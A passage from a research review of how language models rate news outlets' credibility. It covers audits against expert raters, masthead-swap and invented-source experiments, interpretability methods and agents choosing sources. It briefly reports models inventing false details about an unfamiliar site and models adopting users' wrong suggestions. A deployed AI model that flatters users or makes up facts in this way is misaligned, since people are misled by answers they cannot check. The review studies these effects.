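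An earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), gives the prompt, which told each model to judge only the page's contents. But the models did nearly as well when given only the web address. Gemini's F1-score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The models may therefore have recognised outlets from their homepages and rated what they already knew about them. Removing the outlet's name from the page would have helped to test this.

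The researchers also asked the models for keywords to explain each rating. The models gave terms such as "transparency" and "local news" for reliable sites, and "conspiracy" and "Trump" for unreliable ones. Loru and colleagues concluded that models may produce expert-like ratings through associations between words instead of by checking content against standards. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge. The keywords are weak evidence for this, because a model can give plausible reasons that had no part in its answer, and a careful human reader might choose the same words. The test with web addresses is better evidence, because the models had no articles to check.

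In a smaller experiment, 50 Italian volunteers and a group of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents followed the same procedure. They chose five of six criteria, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and decided whether it was reliable. On 27 Italian outlets, the volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The agents rejected every outlet that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but they may have done so simply because they rejected most outlets, including 77% of those the volunteers considered reliable.

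The choice of criteria may be more revealing. The agents consistently ranked ownership transparency among their top three criteria, while the volunteers often ranked it last. NewsGuard also awards points for disclosing ownership. A model could have learned what professional raters look for without learning any of their scores.

### Outlets in Germany and Bangladesh

*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three models' ratings of 47 American and German outlets with those of experts and of people from different political camps. The models agreed closely with the experts, but less closely and less consistently with the public. All three models' ratings of American outlets were closer to those of centre-left respondents, while the pattern for German outlets was more varied.

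Centre-left Americans may hold opinions similar to the experts', in which case a model that followed the experts would also look centre-left. Researchers could test whether a model follows the experts or centre-left opinion by looking at outlets on which the two groups disagree.

Bangladesh is a useful comparison because the main international raters have covered it thinly. Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, asked nine models about the country's 20 most popular outlets. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with one another and 0.45 with expert ratings, almost the same as in Yang and Menczer's audit. The researchers created the expert ratings themselves by surveying journalism experts, so the models couldn't have learned those ratings in training. Models can evidently agree moderately with experts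 even without published scores to copy.

With only twenty outlets, however, a correlation of 0.45 measured for a single model would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0 to 0.74. Six of the models also gave higher ratings to outlets that favoured the Awami League, a left-leaning party that governed Bangladesh until August 2024. That preference is unlikely to come from American raters' opinions of American outlets.

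### Think tanks

Pinto, Gailes and Chew (2025), in *AI Models Rate ‘Right’ Think Tanks Lower*, applied the same method to think tanks. Their own organisation, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), is a think tank. They asked five models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, to score 26 American think tanks out of 5 on 12 criteria. According to The American Spectator's *Artificial Intelligence Requires Human Understanding*, the average scores were 3.9 for centre-left think tanks, 3.4 for both left-wing and centre-right ones, and 2.8 for right-wing ones. On objectivity, the centre-left group averaged 3.4 and the right-wing group 1.8.

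The report emphasises the 1.1-point gap between the centre-left and the right, which reflects both political side and distance from the centre. At a similar distance from the centre, the left-leaning group scored 0.5 or 0.6 points higher, with the centre-left ahead of the centre-right by 3.9 to 3.4 and the left ahead of the right by 3.4 to 2.8. On each side, the group nearer the centre also scored 0.5 or 0.6 points higher than the one farther out. The models' scores therefore fell about as much with distance from the centre as they did from left to right.

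The way the think tanks were grouped may have contributed to this. According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative media-monitoring group, the right-leaning think tanks, including AEI, were those the chatbots themselves classified as being on the right. If so, a model that treats a think tank as partisan may both place it farther from the centre and give it a low score for objectivity.

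Because the five models' ratings were so similar, *AI Models Rate ‘Right’ Think Tanks Lower* infers that "the bias originates in underlying model behavior" and not in individual companies, user data or web searches. The similarity makes one company's private choices an unlikely cause, but it doesn't show that the ratings are biased, since the models would also agree if they all judged the think tanks accurately. To show bias, the researchers would need an independent measure of the think tanks' quality, which their key findings don't include.

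Such measures exist for some fields, though people can dispute them too. Indiana University's *Ranking Think Tanks in Education Policy* found that organisations with conservative agendas tended to be the most successful in advancing their education policies, even when they had less training and expertise. If that is right, some of them may deserve a lower score for research quality in education, but the finding is not evidence about their work on taxes or defence. A fairer test would have models score research papers with the think tank's name removed.

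Rating institutions have also published verdicts on think tanks. Media Bias/Fact Check's *American Enterprise Institute* describes AEI as closely associated with conservatism and mentions funding from corporations connected to the fossil fuel industry. MRC Free Speech America reported that, in the AEI study, OpenAI's model cited "critics" who pointed to donors' interests and a possible lack of balance. The model could have learned this from Media Bias/Fact Check, but many others have made similar criticisms, and users can't tell from the word "critics" whose criticisms these are.

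### Three explanations for a match

A model that agrees with a rater about a news outlet may have learned the rater's published scores, in which case it has inherited the rater's verdict. It may instead have learned the outlet's general reputation from articles, forums and encyclopedias. Some of the people who call an outlet unreliable are repeating a rater, so the model may still have inherited the verdict indirectly. Or the model may have judged the outlet from the same evidence the rater used, such as the outlet's articles and corrections. In that case it hasn't inherited the verdict, even if it learned from raters what to look for.

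A correlation can't separate these explanations, but they predict different behaviour in some cases:

| Case | Learned the scores | Learned the reputation | Judged the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rater has scored an obscure outlet | Matches the rater from the outlet's name alone | Refuses or guesses | Matches only when given the outlet's articles |
| A rater changed an outlet's score after training ended | Repeats the old score | Repeats the old reputation, whether or not it fitted the old score | Follows the articles it is given, old or new |
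| One rater made a mistake about an outlet | Repeats the mistake | Repeats it only if other people did | Avoids it, unless the evidence is misleading |

The same model may also rate different outlets in different ways. It might recall a famous newspaper's score, rely only on reputation for a regional paper, and have to read a new website's articles.

### Tests on obscure and new outlets

Yang and Menczer's audit partly tests the predictions for obscure outlets. Every site in it had an expert rating, yet the models declined to rate many of the unpopular ones, so they hadn't memorised the whole list. A model could still have learned the scores that appeared often in its training text. Among the sites the models did rate, agreement with the experts wasn't clearly lower for less popular sites. One might expect it to be lower if the models depended on reputation, but they had already declined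 to rate many of the sites they had the least information about, which could hide such a difference.

New outlets offer a cleaner test, because a model can't have learned a score or a reputation for a site that didn't exist when its training ended. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) tested 30 sites that appeared after Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024 and 30 established sites, using only articles published after the release for the established ones. Media Bias/Fact Check had rated equal numbers of the 60 sites low, medium and high, so random guesses would be right about 33% of the time. GPT-5.5, answering from memory, was right about 56% of the time.

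The researchers' own system did much better without being given the outlets' names. Llama 3.3 labelled each article for factual accuracy, political bias, propaganda and misleading headlines, using web searches to check the facts. A decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, then turned the labels into a rating for the site, with recent articles counting for more. These ratings matched Media Bias/Fact Check's on 55 of the 60 sites (92%). When the team showed Llama 3.3 articles from these sites, it never correctly identified where they came from.

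A program can therefore reproduce most of a rater's verdicts from articles, without having learned the outlet's score or reputation. This doesn't show that a chatbot does so when asked about an outlet. The decision tree was trained on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of the other 240 sites, so it applied that rater's standards to the new ones. The web searches may also have found other people's opinions of an outlet. GPT-5.5 is much newer than Llama 3.3, so its training data may have included some of the "new" sites.

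In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about each outlet based on professional fact-checkers' criteria, then used the answers to predict its rating. When Eldifrawi and colleagues adapted this method to their own collection of sites, it predicted 85% of the factual accuracy ratings correctly, but most of its errors were on the 30 new sites. We would expect this if the answers came from scores or reputations the model had already learned.

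Models can also generate false reasons to trust an unfamiliar site. Media Bias/Fact Check gives gooddaytemple.com a low credibility rating. Gemma 3 rated it medium and falsely described it as a Californian charity with a four-star rating. Llama 3.3 rated it low, but only because it had no information about the site. An audit that counts matches would record Llama's answer as agreement with the rater.

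### Tests with changed scores and mistakes

None of these audits tested whether models lag behind when a rater changes an outlet's score. NewsGuard could supply test cases, since its reports include each score's history. A researcher could choose sites whose scores changed sharply after a model's training ended, then ask the model about them with and without recent articles. A model that still gave the old rating when shown the recent articles would be relying on what it learned in training.

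That result wouldn't show whether the model had learned the rater's score or the site's reputation. To find out, the researcher would need sites whose scores changed some time before training ended, while most people writing about them still held the old opinion. A model that gave the new score would probably have learned it from the rater, directly or through someone who reported the change.

The audits didn't test for individual raters' mistakes either. Yang and Menczer's combined ratings tend to average out such mistakes. Loru and colleagues compared the models with NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check separately, so their data could show which rater the models match when the two disagree. For example, Media Bias/Fact Check rated Common Dreams much higher than the eight fact-checkers in Lin's comparison did. A model that also rated it highly might have reached that rating without copying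 it. If the model agreed with Media Bias/Fact Check in dozens of similar cases, copying would become more likely, though the model might still have reached the same judgments by applying similar criteria.

A model repeating a rater's factual errors would be stronger evidence. If a rater confused two websites with similar names and gave one of them the other's owner, a model that repeated the wrong owner along with the low rating probably learned both from the rater's page or from someone who copied it. But the model might have confused the names by itself, as five models did with aldf.com, so a researcher would need several errors of different kinds.

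A developer could test for inheritance more directly by training two copies of a small model, one on ordinary web text and one on the same text without the rater's pages or the articles that quote them. If the second copy's ratings were noticeably further from the rater's than the first copy's, the removed text must have contributed to the match. Academic researchers could do this with open datasets, at about the scale of the experiments that put web addresses back into training text.

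## How a source's name changes what a model believes

A model's opinion of an outlet matters most when it changes what the model believes about the outlet's reports. Three studies from 2026 tested for this effect, and their results seem to conflict. Two found that the name attached to a text strongly affected a model's answers. The third found that models changed their beliefs about as much in response to an unreliable news site as to a reliable one.

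### One article under eight mastheads

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao tested vision-language models, which can read a picture of a page. They wrote six news articles on uncontroversial subjects, such as a telescope and a railway, and turned each into a screenshot of a newspaper page. They showed each page under the names of eight outlets, one at a time, and asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" The model had to answer "Yes" or "No".

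A model calculates a probability for each word it might produce next, so the researchers could measure how strongly it leaned towards one answer:

credibility score = ln (probability of "Yes" ÷ probability of "No")

This number is the log-odds of "Yes". At 0, the two answers are equally likely, and each additional point multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 2.7. The table gives average scores from the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, next to Media Bias/Fact Check's factual-reporting scores, where lower numbers are better.

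| Outlet | Model's credibility score | Media Bias/Fact Check (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | +6.32 | 1.4 |
| Reuters | +5.80 | 0.0 |
| *The Guardian* | +4.42 | 1.8 |
| BBC | +3.91 | 2.1 |
| *Daily Mail* | +1.48 | 7.1 |
| *Daily Mirror* | +1.06 | 6.0 |
| *The Sun* | -0.66 | 5.0 |
| *National Enquirer* | -4.59 | 8.0 |

The scores span 10.91 points. For the same six articles, the average scores correspond to a 99.8% probability of "Yes" under the name of the *New York Times* and 1% under that of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. The researchers used a broadsheet layout for the four respected outlets and a tabloid layout for the four tabloids, which may have widened the gap. But with no name on the page, the two layouts' scores differed by a point or less.

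The wording of the question mattered more. With four other questions about credibility, the range was only 3.3 to 4.6 points, and the order of the outlets changed somewhat. The effect persisted in Chinese and Spanish, in screenshots of seven real news sites, and when a logo replaced the name. The outlet's identity clearly affects the answer, but the figure of 11 comes from one model and one question.

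### How closely the scores follow a rater

The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's, but with only eight outlets, the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. A high correlation was also easy to reach because four of the outlets were respected and four were tabloids. A model that could tell the two groups apart but ordered the outlets within each at random would average a correlation of 0.76.

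Of the three British tabloids, Media Bias/Fact Check rates *The Sun* best, then the *Mirror*, then the *Mail*, but the model ranked them in the reverse order. It gave odds of more than 4 to 1 that the *Mail*, which the rater puts in its low tier, was credible. When the model saw logos instead of names, it ranked the *Mail* below the *Mirror*, so small differences may not mean much, but *The Sun* still came last.

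A model that had memorised Media Bias/Fact Check's scores should have put *The Sun* first, whereas one that had learned what people generally write about the three papers could easily have put it last. Fame may also help the *Mail*, whose website is among the most widely read in English, but the researchers did not test this. A comparison of three tabloids can't rule out copying in other cases, but it does show that a model's ratings can correlate highly with a rater's even when some of its judgements probably come from other sources.

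### A trusted name against weak evidence

Liao and Cao also wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. The well-sourced version named people and cited public records, while the poorly sourced one relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The model's average scores were:

| | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| Respected outlet | +4.87 | +1.58 |
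| Tabloid | -1.00 | -4.21 |

Changing the outlet's name moved the score by about 5.8 points, while changing the sourcing moved it by about 3.3. The name's effect was about 1.8 times as large (95% interval 1.4 to 2.4). A poorly sourced article still got a "Yes" under a respected outlet's name, and a well-sourced one got a "No" under a tabloid's.

The researchers describe this as deference to the source over the evidence. But they asked whether the outlet was credible, and a single article is little evidence of that. Someone who read one sloppy report in the *New York Times* could reasonably still call the paper trustworthy. To show that the name makes a model believe weak evidence, the researchers would have needed to ask whether the article's claims were true.

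When the model was asked whether the article cited specific named sources, records or figures, its answers depended on the text and hardly at all on the outlet. This shows that it could distinguish good sourcing from bad.

The outlet's name had more effect than the sourcing in five of the seven models tested, and less in the other two. The ratio of the name's effect to the sourcing's ranged from 0.44 to 3.44 across the models, which had between 2 and 14 billion parameters. A web address in the browser bar could have an effect similar to that of the outlet's name. Changing the byline from an unnamed contributor to Bob Woodward, the Watergate reporter, had much less effect than the sourcing in every model.

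### Where the name takes effect inside the model

Qwen2.5-VL-7B processes a page in 28 steps, called layers. Each layer updates the model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers, and the last layer produces the answer. Liao and Cao used three methods to find the layers at which the outlet's name affects the verdict.

The researchers first trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from the model's internal state. An easy probe, which only had to separate respected outlets from tabloids, was perfect even at layer 1, probably because it used the outlets' names. The researchers therefore trained a harder probe to predict the exact credibility score, and tested it on an outlet left out of its training. It did best at layer 19, where it explained 79% of the variation in scores.

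A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they next tried patching, which changes the internal state and measures the effect. They ran the model on an article under the *Daily Mail*'s name and saved its state at one layer. They then ran it on the same article under the *National Enquirer*'s name, replaced the state at that layer with the saved one, and let the model finish. The result is a number that is usually between 0 and 1:

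transfer = (patched score - *Enquirer* score) ÷ (*Mail* score - *Enquirer* score)

A transfer of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means the model scored the *Enquirer* page as if it came from the *Mail*. Transfer was 0.05 at layer 18, then rose to 0.37 at layer 19, 0.54 at layer 20 and 0.85 at layer 21. With the average scores in the first table, a transfer of 0.85 would lift the *Enquirer* from -4.59 to about +0.6, turning a "No" into a "Yes". InternVL3-8B, a model from another developer, showed the same sharp rise at about the same relative depth.

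The researchers swapped only the part of the model's state at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The test shows that the judgment reaches that point in layers 19 to 21, but it doesn't establish their conclusion that the model forms the judgment in those layers. The model may have retrieved the outlet's reputation earlier, while processing the masthead.

### Turning the effect down

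The third method, steering, pushes the model's internal state in a chosen direction while the model works. To find directions, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks the state into patterns called features. One feature at layer 20 was active for the *Enquirer*, *The Sun* and the *Mirror*. Adding it while the model read a *New York Times* page lowered the score by 3.63 points. Adding a feature for respected outlets while the model read an *Enquirer* page raised the score by only 1.62 points.

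The researchers then tried to stop respected names from raising the scores of poorly sourced articles. Such an article normally scored 5.79 points higher under a respected name than under a tabloid's. Adding the low-credibility feature to the respected outlets' pages cut this gap by 41%, to 3.44, and the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to sourcing. Adding the feature more strongly cut the gap to 0.23. The feature also lowered the scores of respected outlets that the researchers had not used to find it, such as NPR and Al Jazeera, though by less.

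However, the gap closed because the respected outlets lost credibility, while well-sourced tabloid articles gained none. Someone also has to decide which outlets the method should make less credible, which is another way of rating them.

A one-sentence instruction worked better. When the prompt told the model to weigh only the article's evidence and ignore who published it, the gap fell by 89%, and the effect of good sourcing rose from 3.29 points to 8.02. Part of this improvement may occur because the instruction changes the question, by making clear that the user wants a judgment of the article. But the instruction doesn't require access to the model's internal state or a list of outlets.

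### Invented sources with conflicting facts

It is hard to separate the effect of a real outlet's name from everything else a model has learned about that outlet. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this problem in *Whose Facts Win?* by inventing both the sources and the facts. They tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting records.

One pair of tables describes a fictional woman called Sarah Kim. The tables agree on her job, height and eye colour, but one gives her date of birth as October 15, 1986 and the other as August 14, 1987. One table might come from the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and the other from a social media user with a random name. The model has to choose a date, and only the source labels favour either one.

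The researchers asked each question with and without the labels, and measured the difference:

source preference = probability of answer A with the labels - probability of answer A without them

Subtracting the unlabelled probability matters because many models favour whichever table comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. The researchers put every pair in both orders for the same reason. Suppose that, without labels, a model gives the registry's date a probability of 60% when its table comes first and 40% when it comes second. With labels, these rise to 72% and 48%. The preference for the registry is then 12 points in one order and 8 in the other, or 10 on average.

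All 13 models favoured a fact with a named source over one marked as having no source. In the models' combined ranking, government agencies came first, newspapers second, and individual people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Most models also kept to this order when they could answer that the question was impossible to settle, which would often have been the most sensible answer.

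Within each type of source, models favoured the more popular ones, such as newspapers with a larger circulation or accounts with more followers. To check that the models weren't just reacting to a large number, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared.

A model can have a prior about a source's reliability without inheriting a verdict on that source. Nobody has ever rated the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, for example, but a model can generalise from what its training text implies about registries and newspapers. This may benefit an unfamiliar local paper, but also a partisan website with a name like a local paper's.

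Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible. Across 195 combinations of model and comparison, the models usually stated the same preference that their choices showed, but more strongly. In 38 combinations, about a fifth, they stated the opposite preference, so an audit based only on stated preferences would have identified the wrong preferred source.

### When repetition outweighs the source

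Repetition easily overturned the order of preference. When the researchers set one government table against two copies of a table from a single social media user, every model favoured the user's version, even though the second copy added no evidence. The second copy shifted the preference by 30 points on average.

When two different users presented identical tables, the models' preference shifted by 34 points, barely more than when one user's table was repeated. When the researchers printed the table once and named both users above it, the preference shifted by only 6 points, and the models still sided with the government. The models responded mostly to the repeated text and very little to the number of people who supported it.

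A chatbot that searches for information about an outlet may retrieve a rater's report along with several articles that quote it. If the chatbot gives a verdict more weight each time it is repeated, as the models did with the repeated tables, it will mistakenly count one rater's verdict several times. The experiment used short tables of facts and did not allow step-by-step reasoning, so whether chatbots make this error when they search would need a separate test.

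Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but for nearly all of them it did not restore the original order. The researchers therefore trained one of the smaller models, Gemma-3-4B, to ignore repetition. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and showed it each conflict without repetition. The model in training saw the same conflict both with and without a repeated table, and had to match the frozen copy's answer each time. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, was:

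loss = 0.2 × (mismatch without repetition) + 0.8 × (mismatch with repetition)

The larger weight taught the model to ignore the extra copy, and the smaller one discouraged it from changing its other answers. The researchers trained it with newspapers and individuals as sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media users. The training and an instruction to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when a claim from a government source conflicted with one that had no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

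This makes a model more consistent without making its preferences more accurate. If it gives government agencies too much weight, it will now do so even when repeated text would previously have shifted its preference. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that no ranking of sources is right in every context, and that lobbyists can influence governments and other institutions.

### Whether reliable sites change a model's mind more

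*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* tested real outlets again, with a harder task. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the share of Americans who held a particular opinion in 1973. After each answer, they gave the model a figure attributed to a named news site and asked it to answer again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three.

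They ran about 670,000 of these trials with 132 news sites, which they chose so that reliability and popularity varied separately. They measured reliability using Lin and colleagues' combined expert ratings.

They defined the update as the distance between the model's two answers. Suppose a model answers that Africa has 50 countries. If a reliable site gives the number as 108 and the model changes its answer to 70, the update is 20. If an unreliable site gives the same number and the model changes its answer only to 60, the update is 10. Source discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the update and the reliability of the site, so a model that consistently updated more for more reliable sites would have a positive score.

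The 13 models scored between 0.019 and 0.06, where 0 is chance. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored highest. GPT-5, the newest of OpenAI's larger models in the study, scored only 0.032, although it was the best of the 13 at keeping a correct answer when a site contradicted it.

These correlations may understate how well the models use reliability, because the researchers pooled questions with very different units. An update on the size of an economy could be in the billions, while one on the number of pupils per teacher might be 5. Such differences in scale could hide the effect of reliability.

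A second measure avoids this problem by comparing pairs of trials with the same question and the same multiple of the true answer. The models moved their answers further for the more reliable site in 51% or 52% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers counted ties as half, and the models left their answers unchanged in nearly half of all trials, which pulls the figure towards 50%. But even if half the pairs were ties, 52% overall would mean only 54% among the rest, so reliability still made little difference.

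Popularity had about twice the effect of reliability, though both correlations were very small (0.07 and 0.03). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to use popularity as a shortcut for trustworthiness. The preference for high-circulation newspapers among invented sources fits this explanation. It also suggests another reason for caution about inherited verdicts, because models may trust a source for its popularity, which raters don't score.

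### Having an opinion and using it

One prompt in the study told models to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 and then to update more for a more reliable site. Under this prompt, as noted earlier, the models' updates had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.089 with the experts' ratings. The correlation with the experts' ratings is the source discernment score, which was about three times the overall score under this prompt but still low.

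Even the 0.46 correlation may overstate the influence of a site's reputation, because the models rated each site after seeing its claim. A model that found a claim absurd might have given the site a low rating for that reason and then made only a small update, which would produce a correlation even if reputation played no part. Asking for the rating before showing the claim would prevent this.

Another prompt, which described the task as Bayesian updating, also helped the models distinguish between sources, but they changed their beliefs too much overall and abandoned more correct answers. A prompt that makes a model pay attention to sources can therefore make it too easy to persuade.

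Source discernment did not improve when Ashkinaze and colleagues told two models that they had found the claim through a web search. This counts against one possible explanation for the low scores, which is that the models were discounting hearsay from any outlet. That would have been reasonable, since they had only the user's word that the site had made the claim. Hearsay wording does affect models. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, found that 13 of 15 model set-ups changed their probabilities less when a new fact began with "Someone said that" than when the prompt presented it as something they had learned.

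Models can also fail to use an ability they have when no outlet's name is involved. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source supported its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for the size of the survey. Most models could identify the flaw when they reviewed the claim alone. In the discussion, however, the impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Telling the models to check the figures made some of them distrust the impossible statistics, but those models also trusted valid statistics less.

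### Why the results differ

The three experiments on source names gave models different tasks:

| | Eight mastheads | Invented sources | 132 news sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this outlet credible? | Which of two facts is right? | What is the answer now? |
| What the name competes with | The article's sourcing | Another source | The model's own answer |
| What the model needs to know | The outlet's reputation | The type of source, which its name reveals | The site's reliability and how far to move |
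| Measure | Log-odds of "Yes" | Change in the probability of an answer | Size of the change in a number |
| Models | Seven small open ones | 13 open ones | 13, mostly commercial |

A model can do well at the masthead task just by recalling an opinion of the *National Enquirer*. With the invented sources, it has learned nothing about Sarah Kim, so even a weak preference for registries can decide the answer. In the news-site task, the model must recall how reliable a particular site is, compare the site's claim with what it already believes, and turn both into a number, so even a strong opinion of the site may not show in the number.

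The models also differ, and none was tested in all three experiments, so the task may not explain everything. A range of 11 log-odds and a correlation of 0.03 measure different things, so the effect sizes are not comparable and the two figures don't contradict each other.

Evidence from newer models suggests that much of the difficulty lies in recalling how reliable a named site is. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on questions the models had answered correctly. The researchers attributed a wrong answer to a source and stated how often that source had been right before. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. When the user and a more credible source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answers adopted the source's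 more often than the user's.

The models differed widely in how easily they changed their answers. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Sonnet 5 adopted a credible source's answer 98% of the time and Opus 5 only 27%. Sonnet 5 also adopted 78% of users' unsupported suggestions, compared with 21% for Opus 5. Training a model to resist unsupported suggestions from users may therefore also make it less likely to accept a good correction.

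Shapira and colleagues found signs that, in two small open models, agreeing with users' mistakes and accepting corrections from authoritative sources share a cause. They identified 1,000 weights that contributed to agreeing with users' mistakes and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from experts and reference works. Their performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

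Researchers could compare the two directly by asking a model the same questions with a site's name in one version and its track record in the other. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) already uses sources described as accurate 95% or 55% of the time, and researchers could replace those percentages with the names of outlets that have similar records. If the model distinguished between the percentages but not the names, the problem would be in how it recalls or applies information about the outlets. A developer could then help by putting a source's record in the prompt with an explanation of what the number means, since a score alone may have little effect.

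## How a source's name changes what an AI agent selects

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as searching the web, comparing the results and choosing some of them for the user. People who ask an agent for a news article or a hotel usually don't see the results it rejected, so they can't tell whether a source's name influenced the choice. Two studies from 2026 measured this influence, one by offering models equivalent items under different names and the other by letting agents run their own searches.

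### Stated preferences and actual choices

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers. Ten were open models with between 1 and 15 billion parameters, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano. The sources included news outlets, 50 journals and conferences, and 70 online shops.

In the direct test, a model saw only two names and had to say, for example, which news outlet had higher journalistic standards. In the indirect test, it saw two equivalent items with different source names and had to choose an article to publish, a paper for a seminar or a product to buy. The two news articles told the same story in different words, the two papers were paraphrases of one abstract, and the two products had the same description and price. The researchers controlled for the order of the items, then calculated:

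preference percentage = comparisons the source won ÷ comparisons it took part in

If names made no difference, every source would score about 50%. The researchers measured the spread of the scores by their standard deviation. For 60 American and British news outlets, GPT-4.1 Mini's was 29.0 in the direct test and 18.1 in the indirect one. A model that followed one fixed ranking in every comparison would also have a standard deviation of about 29, so GPT-4.1 Mini's ranking was almost perfectly consistent when it was asked about the outlets directly. It followed their names less strictly when it had articles to read.

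This difference is partly reasonable. Someone can think Reuters has higher standards than a tabloid and still find equivalent articles from the two equally good. In the direct test, a model also has only the names to compare, so even a slight preference can decide every comparison.

But exaggeration in the direct test explains only some of the differences between the two tests. Ministral-8B's standard deviation for shops fell from 28.8 in the direct test to 0.4 in the indirect one, perhaps because it nearly always chose whichever product came first. Llama-3.2-1B had stronger preferences among news outlets in the indirect test than in the direct one. When the researchers replaced outlets' names with follower counts, GPT-4.1 Mini favoured outlets with fewer followers in the direct test but tended to choose articles from those with more in the indirect one. The experiment with invented sources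 had produced similar reversals.

Whether a model's preferences affect its behavior also depends on the kind of action. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama et al., 2026) found that models' preferences reliably predicted the advice they gave but did not consistently affect how well they performed tasks. Choosing an article for a user is closer to giving advice, so a source preference may well affect that choice even if the model works equally hard for every source.

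### A medical journal and a computer-vision paper

A model's preference for a source can depend on the subject. Models chose the paper credited to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about medicine, but only 19% of the time when they were about computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics but only 51% for groceries.

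A reader might make the same choice, because a medical journal's reviewers are unlikely to be experts in computer vision. The models were therefore using something more specific than one overall score for each journal. For papers on computational linguistics, however, they ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist translation conference. The subject also mattered less for news outlets, which cover many subjects, so a model may favor an outlet's health reporting because of its reputation for political reporting.

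Models also favoured some versions of a source's name over others. GPT-4.1 Nano chose articles credited to "Associated Press Fact Check" 80% of the time, but only 53% of the time when they were credited to the organisation's X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit such preferences by imitating a trusted name.

### Political bias or trust in an outlet

If a model keeps choosing articles from left-leaning outlets, it may prefer their politics or trust those outlets more. Khan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that sets left, centre and right coverage of an event side by side. For each event, a model read one article of each kind and chose the one it judged to have the best journalistic standards. AllSides also rates outlets' political bias, so the left, centre and right labels are a rating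 institution's verdicts.

The researchers showed the models the articles with their real sources, with no sources, and with the sources swapped. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the names noticeably changed which articles they chose. Models did select right-leaning articles when these carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. But the researchers describe the names as increasing an existing skew against right-leaning articles, so the text probably contributed to the skew too.

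Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, had found a similar pattern in citations. They gave five models 1,340 questions about events in 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article, and counted which article the answer cited:

citation index = (left citations - right citations) ÷ all citations × 100

The index ranged from 5.0 for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.6 for Qwen2.5-14B, with GPT-4o at 9.2. An index of 10 means that 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning article. Relevance is unlikely to explain the gap, because human readers had judged the two articles equally relevant to the question in 94% of a sample of 50 pairs. Dai and colleagues attribute it mainly to the outlets' names, because the models were almost perfect at identifying an outlet's politics from its name but poor at identifying an article's politics from its text.

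These results change how to interpret earlier findings of political bias. A model that selects more left-leaning articles may be responding to the outlets' names rather than the articles' arguments, and a study can't separate the two without hiding or swapping the names. The distinction matters less to a right-leaning outlet, which loses readers either way. The results also don't establish why models favor some outlets' names, or whether those outlets deserve the preference.

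Telling models to ignore the source helped little. Khan and colleagues told models to focus on the quality of the article, adding "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources." The models' preferences hardly weakened, and some grew stronger. Dai and colleagues also found that simple instructions against bias made the skew worse.

A similar instruction worked much better in the masthead experiment, where the original question was about the outlet. Khan's models already had to judge the article, so the instruction may have added little. More elaborate prompts may help. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an automated search for better prompts reduced the effect of outlets' names.

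### Agents that run their own searches

Real search results differ in quality as well as in source, which makes a preference for particular sources harder to measure. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem with 12 agents, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They gave the agents 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for academic papers. Each agent wrote a search query, saw up to ten results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address, and selected as many as it liked.

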